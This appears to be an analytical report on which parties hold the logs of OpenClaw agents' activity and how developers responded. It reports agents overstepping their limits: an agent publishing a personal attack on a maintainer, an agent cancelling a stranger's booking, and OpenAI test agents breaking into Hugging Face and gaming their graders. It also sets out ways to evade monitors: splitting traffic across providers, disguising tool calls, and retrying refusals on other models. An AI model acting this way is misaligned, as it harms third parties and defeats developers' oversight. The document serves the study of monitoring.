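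Moltbook held records that neither the researchers nor the developers had. Its public interface showed how many votes a post had but not who had cast them. When Riegler and Gautam collected a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity, it had 65,306 upvotes, and they could not tell whether many agents had endorsed it or someone had manipulated the count. An investigator with the forum's voting records and its list of which owner had claimed which account could probably have found out.

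Wiz found that the forum's exposed database also held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. In some of them, one agent had passed OpenAI API keys to another. Researchers working from public posts would not have seen these conversations, but the developers of the models at either end would have, because a model has to write a message before the harness can send it and read one before responding.

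| Part of an episode | Model developer | Forum | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Those its models wrote or read, plus anything its staff look up | All of them | All of them |
| Instructions and memory behind a post | For agents using its models, as far as the request includes them | No | For their own agents |
| Private messages between agents | Those its models wrote or read | All of those sent through the forum | For their own agents |
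| Who voted, and who read without posting | For agents using its models, if the harness reports it | Yes, for accounts that were logged in | For their own agents |
| Which accounts belong to one person | Only among its own customers | From registration records, if those are accurate | Their own |
| What a command did on the agent's machine | Only what the harness reports back | No | Yes |

An owner can read a full transcript of their own agent's work, but the developer holds such text for many owners who don't know each other. Only a developer could notice, for example, that the same paragraph had appeared in requests from 300 unrelated customers, and that 40 of their agents had then tried to run the command in it. The forum's operator would see that those accounts had loaded the page, but not what they did next unless they posted about it there.

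Only the owner can look at the machine to see whether the command worked, and only they know whether they stopped the agent halfway or finished the job by hand.

Comparing two of these records can reveal facts that neither shows alone. While Moltbook's database was open, anybody could rewrite any post. If a stranger had changed an agent's harmless advice into an instruction to install malware, the developer's log would contain the original wording and the forum would display the new one. An investigator with only the forum's copy could easily have blamed the agent.

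## Agents that use several developers' models

Even a single agent's records can be spread across several companies, because its owner can change the model it uses at any time. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer. Its owner later said the agent had used models from several providers.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) that the project was struggling with low-quality contributions from programming agents, so it required a human to show that they understood any new code.

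The agent MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement from its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun. Shambaugh had written up that task and reserved it for beginners, so closing the contribution was routine. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and later posted an apology. In a follow-up to his first post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its blog and not to his account of the events.

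Shambaugh then collected the agent's public GitHub activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period, on 11 February. Afterwards it kept blogging and offering code to other projects. Its owner left it running for six days before coming forward.

The owner, who remains anonymous, called the agent a social experiment. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and blog about the work. In a statement Shambaugh quotes, the owner describes supervising it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The owner says that when the agent reported the criticism, they told it only to act more professionally.

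Shambaugh also reports that the owner switched between models from multiple providers "such that no one company had the full picture". Neither he nor the owner names the models. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the underlying model as unidentified.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the owner could not say which "specific model iteration" had added or changed some of these lines, and blamed the agent's early contact with Moltbook. If that is accurate, one developer's model may have written an instruction that another developer's model later followed. The second developer would have received the instruction in the prompt, with nothing to show where it came from.

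It is still unknown how far the owner directed the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. The agent researched him and produced several posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have, which favours the first explanation. But the owner could send it messages throughout the 59 hours, and outsiders have no logs of its activity beyond those on GitHub. Willison (2026) thinks an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but notes that an owner can easily prompt one to do it while keeping full control.

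The developer whose model wrote the attack could probably have narrowed this down by checking its log for an instruction from the owner shortly before the post, if the request still contained that part of the conversation.

No developer is known to have noticed the attack or acted on it. One may have quietly suspended an account, but the agent could then have continued on another company's model. The agent stopped its activity on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked its owner to shut it down. Since nobody has named the models, outsiders don't know which companies to ask.

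### Ordinary reasons to mix models

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents the switching between models as a deliberate way to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent did. Shambaugh's wording could also mean that this was a side effect of the switching, and many owners mix models without trying to hide anything.

One reason to use several developers' models is cost. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw owner suggests sending a morning briefing to a cheap model and complex design work to the most expensive one. Organisations also make it easy to mix models. The portal described in United Nations University's *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it* lets users add their own keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Gemini and eight other model providers, and each model becomes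 available as soon as its key is added.

Sometimes the software switches between developers' models. Claw Planet, an unofficial OpenClaw reference, shows a list with a Claude model first, an OpenAI model second and a Gemini model third. If the first is unavailable because of an outage, a usage limit or a login error, OpenClaw tries the next. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* describes an automatic setting in which the router picks a model for each request. Two steps of the same task can therefore go to different developers without the owner choosing either.

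Attackers also mix models. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that AWS described a Russian-speaking attacker who used multiple commercial AI services. But a developer that noticed an agent switching models would learn very little about its owner's intentions, because a cautious business and a criminal might use the same settings.

### What each route reveals, and to whom

When an agent sends all its model requests through a router, the router receives them all, whichever developer's models they are for. Each developer receives only the requests for its own models, usually under the router's account.

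OpenRouter evidently records which requests come from OpenClaw, which model answers them and how many tokens they use, because it publishes those totals. It could produce them without storing the text of prompts or responses. A router that stores only counts could show that an agent moved from Claude to Gemini at noon, but not what the agent was doing. How much of an agent's activity a router can reconstruct therefore depends on the router's retention rules and its customers' settings.

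An agent's requests may also pass through a private intermediary. rogs.me's *How I configured OpenClaw's multi-model setup so you don't have to* (2026) describes an employee connecting OpenClaw to his employer's proxy, which gives staff free access to selected models. One of them is GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained. If the employer runs the model itself or rents it from a hosting company, OpenAI receives none of the requests. The employer could identify which employee each request came from, but a hosting company might see only that it came from the employer.

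Amazon (Bedrock), Google (Vertex AI) and Microsoft (Azure) sell access to several developers' models. When the cloud company runs a model on its own computers, it receives the requests and is the natural party to check them for abuse. The developer receives only what its contract with the cloud company provides, which might be full requests, reports of serious misuse, or nothing about individual customers.

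Google is the developer when a customer uses Gemini on Vertex AI, but it hosts a competitor's model when the customer uses Claude there, so the brand on the invoice doesn't determine who holds the data. A cloud company that hosts models from several developers may be able to follow one customer across all of them, much as a router can.

Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who reach Claude through a cloud platform, but Anthropic can't enforce it on traffic it never learns about. The company evidently does get some information about cloud customers. It reported that the networks copying Claude had spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, though the cloud companies may have supplied some of this information.

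Some businesses have a zero-data-retention contract, under which the developer does not keep the text of a request after processing it. The developer can still run a misuse classifier while the model is answering and block the reply. But if an agent's post later causes trouble, an investigator cannot search for the request that produced it. The marker strings that Chocron and colleagues propose would help the investigation only if the developer had already been searching for them as requests arrived.

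A contract that bars a developer from keeping a customer's requests may make an exception for suspected misuse. The developer would then keep the requests its classifier flagged but not the ordinary-looking ones around them, which an investigator might need in order to understand how several steps fit together. The contract also binds only the developer that signed it, so a router between the customer and the developer may keep its own copy of the requests, and so may the next developer on an agent's list.

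When an agent's owner runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company can see the requests. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) gives instructions for two ways of moving an agent to open models. A company can host the model, in which case it receives the text, or the owner can run the model locally, so that nobody else does. Hugging Face recommends the local option for privacy and full control. Shambaugh warns that the major developers can't apply their safeguards to open models on personal computers.

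Victims of an attack by agents may know no more than model developers do about which models the agents used. According to Willison, after agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company did not know at first whether a hosted model or an open-weight one had powered them.

The table shows who can see each kind of information, but not whether a company keeps it or looks at it.

| Route | Text of a request | Identity of the customer | Sequence of the agent's requests |
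|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API or subscription | Developer | Developer | Developer, for its own models |
| The same, with zero data retention | Developer, while the model is answering | Developer | Mostly lost afterwards, except for any flagged requests |
| Cloud platform that runs the model | Cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows it | Cloud company | Cloud company, for the models it runs |
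| Router to a developer's servers | Router and developer | Router, and the developer only through an identifier | Router for everything sent through it, developer for its own share |
| Router to a company hosting an open-weight model | Router and host, but not the model's developer | Router | Router for everything sent through it, host for its own share |
| Owner's hardware | Owner | Owner | Owner |

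An agent can switch models during a task. For example, it might start on Gemini, write a script with a local model, and then return to Gemini to finish the job. If the script were still in the conversation, Google would receive it but would have no record of Gemini having written it.

### Which models OpenClaw agents use

The best public figures come from routers. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed 504 models used with the harness by early December 2026, along with the ten most used that month. Added up by developer, those ten models processed about 8.5 trillion tokens:

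| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens in the month | Share of the top ten's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 1 | 3.03 trillion | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.91 trillion | 34% |
| MiniMax | 1 | 1.41 trillion | 17% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.69 trillion | 8% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.35 trillion | 4% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.13 trillion | 1% |

No model from Anthropic or Google made the list, and the four developers at the top are all Chinese.

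These figures are a poor guide to OpenClaw as a whole. They leave out owners who use a developer's API directly, sign in with a subscription or run a model at home. They also depend on apps "opting into usage tracking", in OpenRouter's words. The sample probably leans towards cheap models, because a router is more useful to someone who compares prices every week than to someone who uses only Claude. The owner who wrote about his Jetson found that OpenClaw worked "dramatically better with Claude", and owners who agree may well get Claude directly from Anthropic.

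Token counts are also a bad measure of how many agents use a model or how much they do. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and sends 100,000 tokens each time uses 144 million tokens in a 30-day month before it does any work. An agent on the same schedule that starts a new session at each wake-up and sends 5,000 tokens uses 7.2 million. The first agent counts for twenty times as much in the ranking, though both may only be checking whether there is anything to do.

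A model's developer may not have received the requests either. DeepSeek's models have open weights, so other companies can host them, and the ranking counts the tokens under DeepSeek whichever company hosted the model.

Despite these biases, the figures give a minimum for how much activity the best-known developers would miss. In one month, OpenClaw agents exchanged more than 8 trillion tokens through one router with models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not train. Monitoring limited to those three companies would not have captured these exchanges directly.

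### What splitting hides

The owner of MJ Rathbun was probably right that no single company could see everything the agent did, but at least one may still have seen enough to notice the attack.

How much each developer sees of a split run depends on how the owner divides it. Suppose a run takes twelve requests and the harness rotates them among developers A, B and C, so that A receives requests 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the harness resends the whole conversation each time, request 10 includes everything that happened in the first nine, and A misses only the end. Rapid switching of this kind can therefore show every developer nearly the whole run, even though it looks the most evasive. If the harness instead gives each developer a separate job of four requests with its own short brief, each developer receives about a third of the work and may learn nothing about the rest.

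Rotation would still disrupt the method that Wang and colleagues used to rebuild sessions. Their rule links a request to one that is exactly one turn earlier, and developer A has no two consecutive requests. The beginnings of the requests still match, so A could relax the rule to allow skipped turns, but this would produce more mistaken links.

Request 4 also contains replies that are attributed to the model but that Developer A's model never produced. If Developer A had kept its model's earlier outputs, it could compare them with these replies and infer that another model had taken some of the turns, though a harness that edits or shortens its history could create the same mismatch. No developer appears to have said that it runs this check.

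In the MJ Rathbun case, the most important evidence was probably in a single request and its reply. The request had to include information about Shambaugh and the closed contribution, and the reply had to contain the post. Whichever company ran the model for that request had most of what it needed to recognise a personal attack on a named individual, even if a competitor had handled every earlier request.

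An agent breaking into a gym's booking system revealed even more in one message. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, as finding "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It then reported that it had tested this on the first person on the waiting list, and that its owner had moved up from fourth place to third. Anyone reading that message would know the weakness, what the agent had done to a stranger and who had benefited, without needing the earlier requests.

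Splitting work among developers' models hides harm much more effectively when the harm lies in a combination of steps. Azarafrooz simulated password thefts spread over several sessions, and even a detector with the whole log had trouble detecting them once the wording was softened. If a different developer had served each session, no developer could have assembled that log. An agent's memory notes might reveal some of the connection between sessions, but only if the agent had written down the incriminating part.

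Using several developers' models also weakens any rule that depends on repetition. Suppose each developer reviews an account after five flagged requests in a week, and an agent triggers eight. A single developer would review the account, but if the flags were spread evenly over four developers, each would see only two and none would review it. An operation as large as GTG-1002 would be harder to hide this way, because a quarter of its thousands of requests is still a large number. A single agent like MJ Rathbun produces so little traffic that dividing it could prevent a review.

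Having several models gives an owner more chances to get past a refusal. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites. One of his readers replied that the owner could have asked for an emotional argument against discrimination instead. If each of four models refused a request 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would comply would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In practice the chance may be lower, since models often refuse for similar reasons. An owner who tries one developer's model after another also exposes the plan to more companies.

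Making a block last may be the bigger difficulty for developers. Readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. If the agent read the string while using Claude, it might have stopped. A model from another company would probably have treated the string as meaningless text and carried on.

Suspending an account could have much the same result. OpenClaw would probably handle a key that no longer works as an ordinary login error, so an agent with a list of fallback models would move to the next one. The agent would keep its memory and personality files, and its owner might not notice the suspension until they checked which company was billing them.

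## How developers responded to OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, Anthropic and Google cut off OpenClaw agents whose owners had signed in with a flat-rate subscription, and Google suspended some of the owners. Both companies objected to how the agents accessed their models, and neither cited the agents' behavior, on Moltbook or elsewhere, as a reason. By mid-March, OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator and Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook.

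### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic emailed Peter Steinberger to ask him to rename Clawdbot. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) reports that he attributed the request to trademark concerns. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* reports that he said the company had sent someone internal instead of its lawyers. He also said the software was "all vibe-coded", meaning that AI had written it from his plain-language instructions, and that he didn't know if any company would touch it. Owners could still use Claude after the renaming.

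The later disputes were about subscriptions. TBPN Digest (2026) describes tokens used through a Claude subscription as ten times cheaper than those bought through the API, so owners had a good reason to run their agents on a subscription. When an owner signs in, the program receives an OAuth token, a credential that it sends with its requests in place of an API key.

In January, Anthropic blocked one way of doing this by adding safeguards against programs posing as Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that the safeguards disrupted users of OpenCode, a popular open-source programming agent. Anthropic then put the rule in writing. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, the new terms dated from 17–20 February, limited subscribers' tokens to Claude Code and Claude.ai, and required an API key for any other software.

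Anthropic announced a further cut-off for noon Pacific time on 4 April, so many owners must have carried on regardless. TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Code to Charge Extra for OpenClaw Usage* quotes an email telling customers they could no longer use their "subscription limits for third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". Anthropic was starting with OpenClaw and would soon extend the policy to all third-party harnesses. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that owners could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but only with an API key or a new pay-as-you-go option called extra usage.

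Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." According to Noqta, Anthropic said the harnesses put an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and full refunds.

The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise by up to 50 times, and that Steinberger, who was working for OpenAI by then, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. On 10 April, Anthropic briefly suspended his access to Claude.

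Anthropic had softened its position by 21 April. KOCPC quotes OpenClaw's documentation at that time: "Anthropic staff told us OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again". The Claude CLI is Claude Code run from a command line. OpenClaw could therefore pass work to a copy of Claude Code that the owner had signed in to, and the usage would count towards the owner's subscription.

Owners were now relying on what staff had reportedly told a software project. In a Hacker News thread that Steinberger joined as steipete, one user said that people had built automated workflows based on similar assurances in tweets. That user feared another reversal because Anthropic's documentation recommended using a new mode for scripts, and that mode didn't accept subscription logins.

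In May, Anthropic announced a compromise under which outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit from 15 June. According to Zed, which makes programming software, the credit would be worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Subscribers who used it up could continue at API prices. But on 15 June, Anthropic paused the change. In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, it told subscribers that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits", which its April email had said they could no longer do. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

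By November, Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code no longer contained a plain ban on using subscription tokens in other tools. Outside developers may not offer a Claude.ai login in their own applications, send requests through their users' plans, or collect and store login tokens. A subscriber may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even on another company's platform. Anthropic can enforce these rules without notice.

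OpenClaw's Claude CLI route seems to fit the terms. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* explains that the harness starts the owner's local copy of Claude Code and never reads its login tokens. OpenClaw also supports a long-lived "setup token", which an owner creates in Claude Code and pastes into OpenClaw. Supporting this token is harder to reconcile with the ban on storing tokens, although the token stays on the owner's machine and the rule is about what developers do. When OpenClaw uses a setup token to contact Anthropic directly, it sends a Claude Code version number, because Anthropic uses that number to decide which newer models the program can access.

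### Google's suspensions

Google acted more abruptly. Its AI programming tool, Antigravity, gives subscribers access to Gemini, and some OpenClaw owners had been using their Antigravity login to run their agents. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the first wave of complaints to around 12–14 February, when users began getting "permission denied" errors.

Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, explained the suspensions in a post on X quoted by VentureBeat. He said that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had made Antigravity much worse for other customers, so Google needed to cut off the users responsible quickly. He added that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms of service, and that Google would give them a way back, though its capacity was limited. "Malicious" is a strong word for this, since Mohan didn't describe any fraud or hacking, only people "not using the product as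 intended".

It is unclear how much access the suspended users lost. PiunikaWeb reported that they were locked out of their entire Google accounts, including YouTube, and some users gave similar accounts online. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off only their access to Antigravity. On Google's developer forum, the user who wrote *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account* had lost both Antigravity and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, but not their whole Google account.

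Steinberger called the bans "pretty draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity. In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), he added: "Even Anthropic pings me and is nice about issues. Google just... bans?"

A DeepMind spokesperson said Google did not intend to permanently ban using Antigravity with third-party platforms, but wanted such use to follow its terms. The forum user had filled in Google's appeal form and promised not to repeat the mistake, but was still waiting for an answer. It is unclear how many people regained access and how many Google refused.

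Google may also have suspended some people who never used OpenClaw. In *My account has been suspended, and I don’t understand why*, a user says they never installed it, but had let an extension use their Google login to check their Antigravity quota and had signed in to Antigravity with four family accounts. This is one person's self-report, but it suggests that Google was looking for any unusual use of an Antigravity login, not just OpenClaw.

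### OpenAI and Meta

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference in San Francisco on 3 February that Moltbook might be a passing fad "but OpenClaw is not", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). He was impressed by the combination of writing code and operating a computer, and pointed to OpenAI's Codex as a tool with similar abilities.

On 15 February, Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. Altman promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project that "OpenAI will continue to support" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). He expected personal agents to become a core part of OpenAI's products soon and called the future "extremely multi-agent" (The Decoder, *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*).

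In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger was more cautious. He wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said would need access to the newest models and much more thought about safety.

OpenAI also seems to have been more welcoming to subscribers who use outside harnesses. TBPN Digest reported in February that OpenAI still let them use its subscriptions with third-party agents, and by November OpenClaw's documentation listed OpenAI's Codex as a subscription option. But a user in the April Hacker News thread asked Steinberger whether OpenAI had ever said precisely what it allowed. OpenAI may have had a clear policy that this user had missed, or it may have tolerated the practice without a clear one.

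When Meta bought Moltbook, it hired the forum's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, into Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research unit. They were due to start on 16 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, which also reports that a Meta spokesperson called the forum's "always-on directory" of agents a novel step. In a post quoted by The Decoder, Vishal Shah of Meta wrote that Moltbook had created a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

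That description was generous, since six weeks earlier one person could register a million accounts on the site and a stranger could take over any account. A working registry would still help investigators, because it would connect an agent's account to a person regardless of which company's model the agent ran on.

### What staff said about Moltbook

Altman's remark about Moltbook was mainly a prediction about its popularity. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, said at the same conference that most people weren't ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers. He was talking about OpenClaw, and he was concerned about what an agent might do on its owner's machine, not what agents might do to one another.

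Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took more interest in the forum. In *Import AI 443*, the 2 February issue of his newsletter, he compared Moltbook to an early flight by the Wright brothers (Clark, 2026). Previous demonstrations of agents working together had mostly involved tens or perhaps hundreds of them, while Moltbook had tens of thousands in a messy, real setting.

Clark described the site as a "giant, shared, read/write scratchpad". He asked whether agents might use it to influence newcomers with no history and to coordinate on a large scale. He also wondered what would happen if agents had a currency or posted paid jobs for humans. A developer might train a new model on the forum's most productive threads, and that model could then join the forum.

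He expected people to need "translation agents" to follow such conversations, and worried that these agents might be swayed by what they read. He also thought that once open-weight models could support agents like these, nobody would be able to control them through the big companies' platforms.

Clark appears to have replied in the comments on Import AI that evidence of humans posting on Moltbook didn't change his view much. He was interested in a shared site where agents read and write, which he expected to produce "some emergent effects" eventually.

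Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, evidently learned about these possibilities by reading the forum's public posts. One of the popular posts he mentions was about an agent moving from Anthropic's Claude to Kimi K2.5. His essay doesn't discuss what Anthropic could see in its logs about that agent or any other.

In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, independent researcher Michelle De Mooy (2026) complained that most media coverage had missed the larger issue by treating Moltbook as either a curiosity or a puppet show run by humans. She reported that more than 2.8 million agents had signed up by late February, although sign-ups are a poor guide to how many agents were active.

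Clark's essay is good evidence that at least one senior person at a developer recognised Moltbook as a multi-agent event within days. But it appeared in a personal newsletter, and none of the restrictions Anthropic announced afterwards dealt with the questions he raised. Anthropic may have investigated the forum without saying so.

### The reasons companies gave

Some measures appear more than once in this table because the company gave several reasons.

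| Stated reason | Measures |
|---|---|
| Trademark | Anthropic's request to rename Clawdbot (January) |
| Terms of service or unauthorised access | Anthropic's block on programs posing as Claude Code (January) and its rule on subscription tokens (February); Google's suspensions (February) |
| Capacity | Google's suspensions (February); Anthropic's separate billing (April) |
| Price | Anthropic's separate billing (April) and the monthly credit it later paused (May) |
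| Security | None of these measures |
| Interaction among agents | None of the restrictions, though Altman and Meta both presented it as an opportunity |

Nobody gave security as a reason, even though OpenClaw had many security problems. VentureBeat noted that Google had presented its suspensions as a matter of access. Perhaps neither company considered the risks serious enough to restrict OpenClaw, or perhaps they thought the risks were the owner's responsibility, since the harness runs on the owner's machine. Either way, an owner who paid API prices could have kept using the same insecure setup.

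### Capacity or favouritism?

Critics accused the companies of protecting their own products. In late January, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson said Anthropic was blocking OpenCode and other harnesses in "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". VentureBeat argued that the companies wanted agents inside their own products, where they could collect all the telemetry and subscription revenue.

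The capacity problem was probably real. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been struggling to maintain enough computing power. It also reported that a person might send a chatbot dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while an autonomous programming agent can make thousands of requests. Flat-rate plans depend on most customers using less than their limit, and an agent that runs continuously can use all of it. Anthropic had also restricted its own harness, Claude Code, in 2025, after saying that some users were running it around the clock.

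But the shortage of capacity doesn't explain why Anthropic's rule depended on which harness a subscriber used, because Anthropic could have lowered the limits for every subscriber or only for the heaviest users. Under the April rule, a subscriber could run Claude Code all day at the subscription price but couldn't use an OpenClaw agent at that price even to sort a few emails. Anthropic said it needed to give priority to customers who used its core products, which comes close to accepting the critics' description.

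VentureBeat also pointed to the timing of Google's action, saying it would cut off a tool now linked to OpenAI. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because the errors began on about 12 February and Altman didn't announce Steinberger's hiring until the 15th. Google might have heard earlier, since Steinberger had been talking to several AI companies, but the load on Antigravity is a simpler explanation.

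An owner could still run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription nine months after VentureBeat declared, in February, that the era of "bring your own agent" was ending. This is further evidence that Anthropic, at least, did not plan to lock out other harnesses permanently.

### Where the agents went

Owners who lost cheap access could pay per use, switch to another developer's model or run a model on their own computer. There is some evidence that owners did each of these things, but none of it shows how many did.

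Staying with Claude at API prices could be expensive. OpenClaw's documentation lists Claude Opus 5.5, the default for new Claude setups in November, at $4 per million input tokens. At that price, the 144 million tokens a month that an agent can use on half-hourly wake-ups alone would cost $576. The discount for recently processed text would rarely help, because the listed cache lasts only five minutes. The monthly cost is about 29 times that of a $20 subscription, so The Next Web's figure of up to 50 times is believable for heavy users.

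An owner can reduce this bill without leaving Anthropic. The same schedule on Opus 5.5 costs $28.80 a month if the agent starts a new 5,000-token session at each wake-up. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so even an agent that resends its full history would cost about $14.40 a month. These prices weaken the argument that metering must drive people away, though they date from months after the April change.

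The evidence that owners switched developers is mostly their own angry statements. Some Google users said they would stop using Gemini, and when Anthropic announced its monthly credit in May, some of its customers claimed to be switching to Codex. OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex at the time. People who say on X that they will leave may not follow through, and someone who switches to Codex for programming may still run OpenClaw on Claude.

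Other owners may have begun to use models from several developers at once. Skeptiklog's *Anthropic Locked OpenClaw Out. Model Routing Became the Only Rational Response* (2026) argued that the April cut-off had turned routing between developers from a way to save money into a precaution. This is a blogger's opinion, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because an owner who has lost access once has good reason to add a fallback.

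In OpenRouter's figures for early December, no Claude or Gemini model was among the ten most used with OpenClaw, which is consistent with this story. But a router's figures are probably biased towards cheap models, which could explain the absence of Claude and Gemini even without any enforcement. A comparison with figures from before January would be more informative.

Evidence for a move to local models is even weaker. Hugging Face published instructions for moving an OpenClaw agent to open models, which make switching easier but don't show how many owners followed them. Running a capable model locally also requires hardware that many people with a $20 subscription don't have.

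### What enforcement did to visibility

The suspensions and blocks show that a developer can recognise outside harnesses across many accounts and act quickly. But subscription logins make that recognition unusually easy. Google issues Antigravity tokens for use in Antigravity, so it only needs to notice that a request came from another program. With an API key, any program is allowed to send requests, so the developer would have to recognise OpenClaw from its prompts or other features.

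Ana, Ben and Chen all pay by API key, so the measures against subscription use wouldn't have affected them. Chen's agent could have written the ticket script during Google's suspensions, while a subscriber whose agent only sorted invoices could have lost access.

When an owner moves from a subscription to an API key with the same company, the developer still receives the requests. It may get a clearer view of them, because the owner no longer has a reason to disguise the harness as something else. But paying by the token encourages owners to start a new session at each wake-up, which would drop Ana's message about the four tickets from later requests. It is unknown whether many owners made this change, but the difference between $576 and $28.80 a month is a strong incentive.

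The Claude CLI route probably gives Anthropic a better view of an OpenClaw agent's activity than a setup token does. Claude Code runs the agent's turns and resumes the saved session after a restart. Since Claude Code normally labels its requests with a session identifier, Anthropic should be able to link the agent's requests without guesswork. This is an inference, because OpenClaw's documentation doesn't confirm which labels reach Anthropic. Those labels might also make OpenClaw harder to detect, because its requests would come from a genuine copy of Claude Code.

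A change in newer Claude models may also make it easier to rebuild sessions from API traffic, although the change probably had nothing to do with OpenClaw. Models such as Claude Fable 5.1 tie the reasoning they keep from earlier turns to the exact text that came before it, so a harness that edits the start of a conversation can make that reasoning unusable. OpenClaw therefore keeps the original system prompt fixed on these models and adds changes later in the conversation. Wang and colleagues' method for rebuilding sessions needs requests to begin with the same text, so it should work better on this traffic.

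When an agent's owner switches to another developer's model or a local one, the first developer can no longer see the agent's activity in its logs, except for any output that its remaining customers' agents read. Clark warned about losing control of agents with open-weight models, but a developer also loses the ability to monitor them.

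## When one developer holds all the logs: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A developer usually has only part of the record of what several agents do together. OpenAI had nearly all of it for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, running on the company's own test systems, exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and many of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI kept the transcripts, but it didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

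### The board and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

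OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package store, and they discovered they could leave notes for one another there. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run left the first note on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a missing file.

The board used in the attack started on 8 July. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files to it. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for clues in its systems. They reached production servers, collected credentials and copied some private code and data.

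In this episode, long chains of agents acted on one another's messages, something researchers never documented on Moltbook. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator.

### What OpenAI logged and what it monitored

METR received about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It estimates that these transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Resets of the test machines had erased some of the rest. Some agents also passed files through outside services. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent disguised one tool call as another.

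The remaining evidence was clear from a single session. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Detecting the softened attacks that Azarafrooz simulated, by contrast, requires combining several innocent-looking sessions.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had also switched off the misuse classifiers it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do. That left ordinary security software, which watches networks and credentials but doesn't read what agents write.

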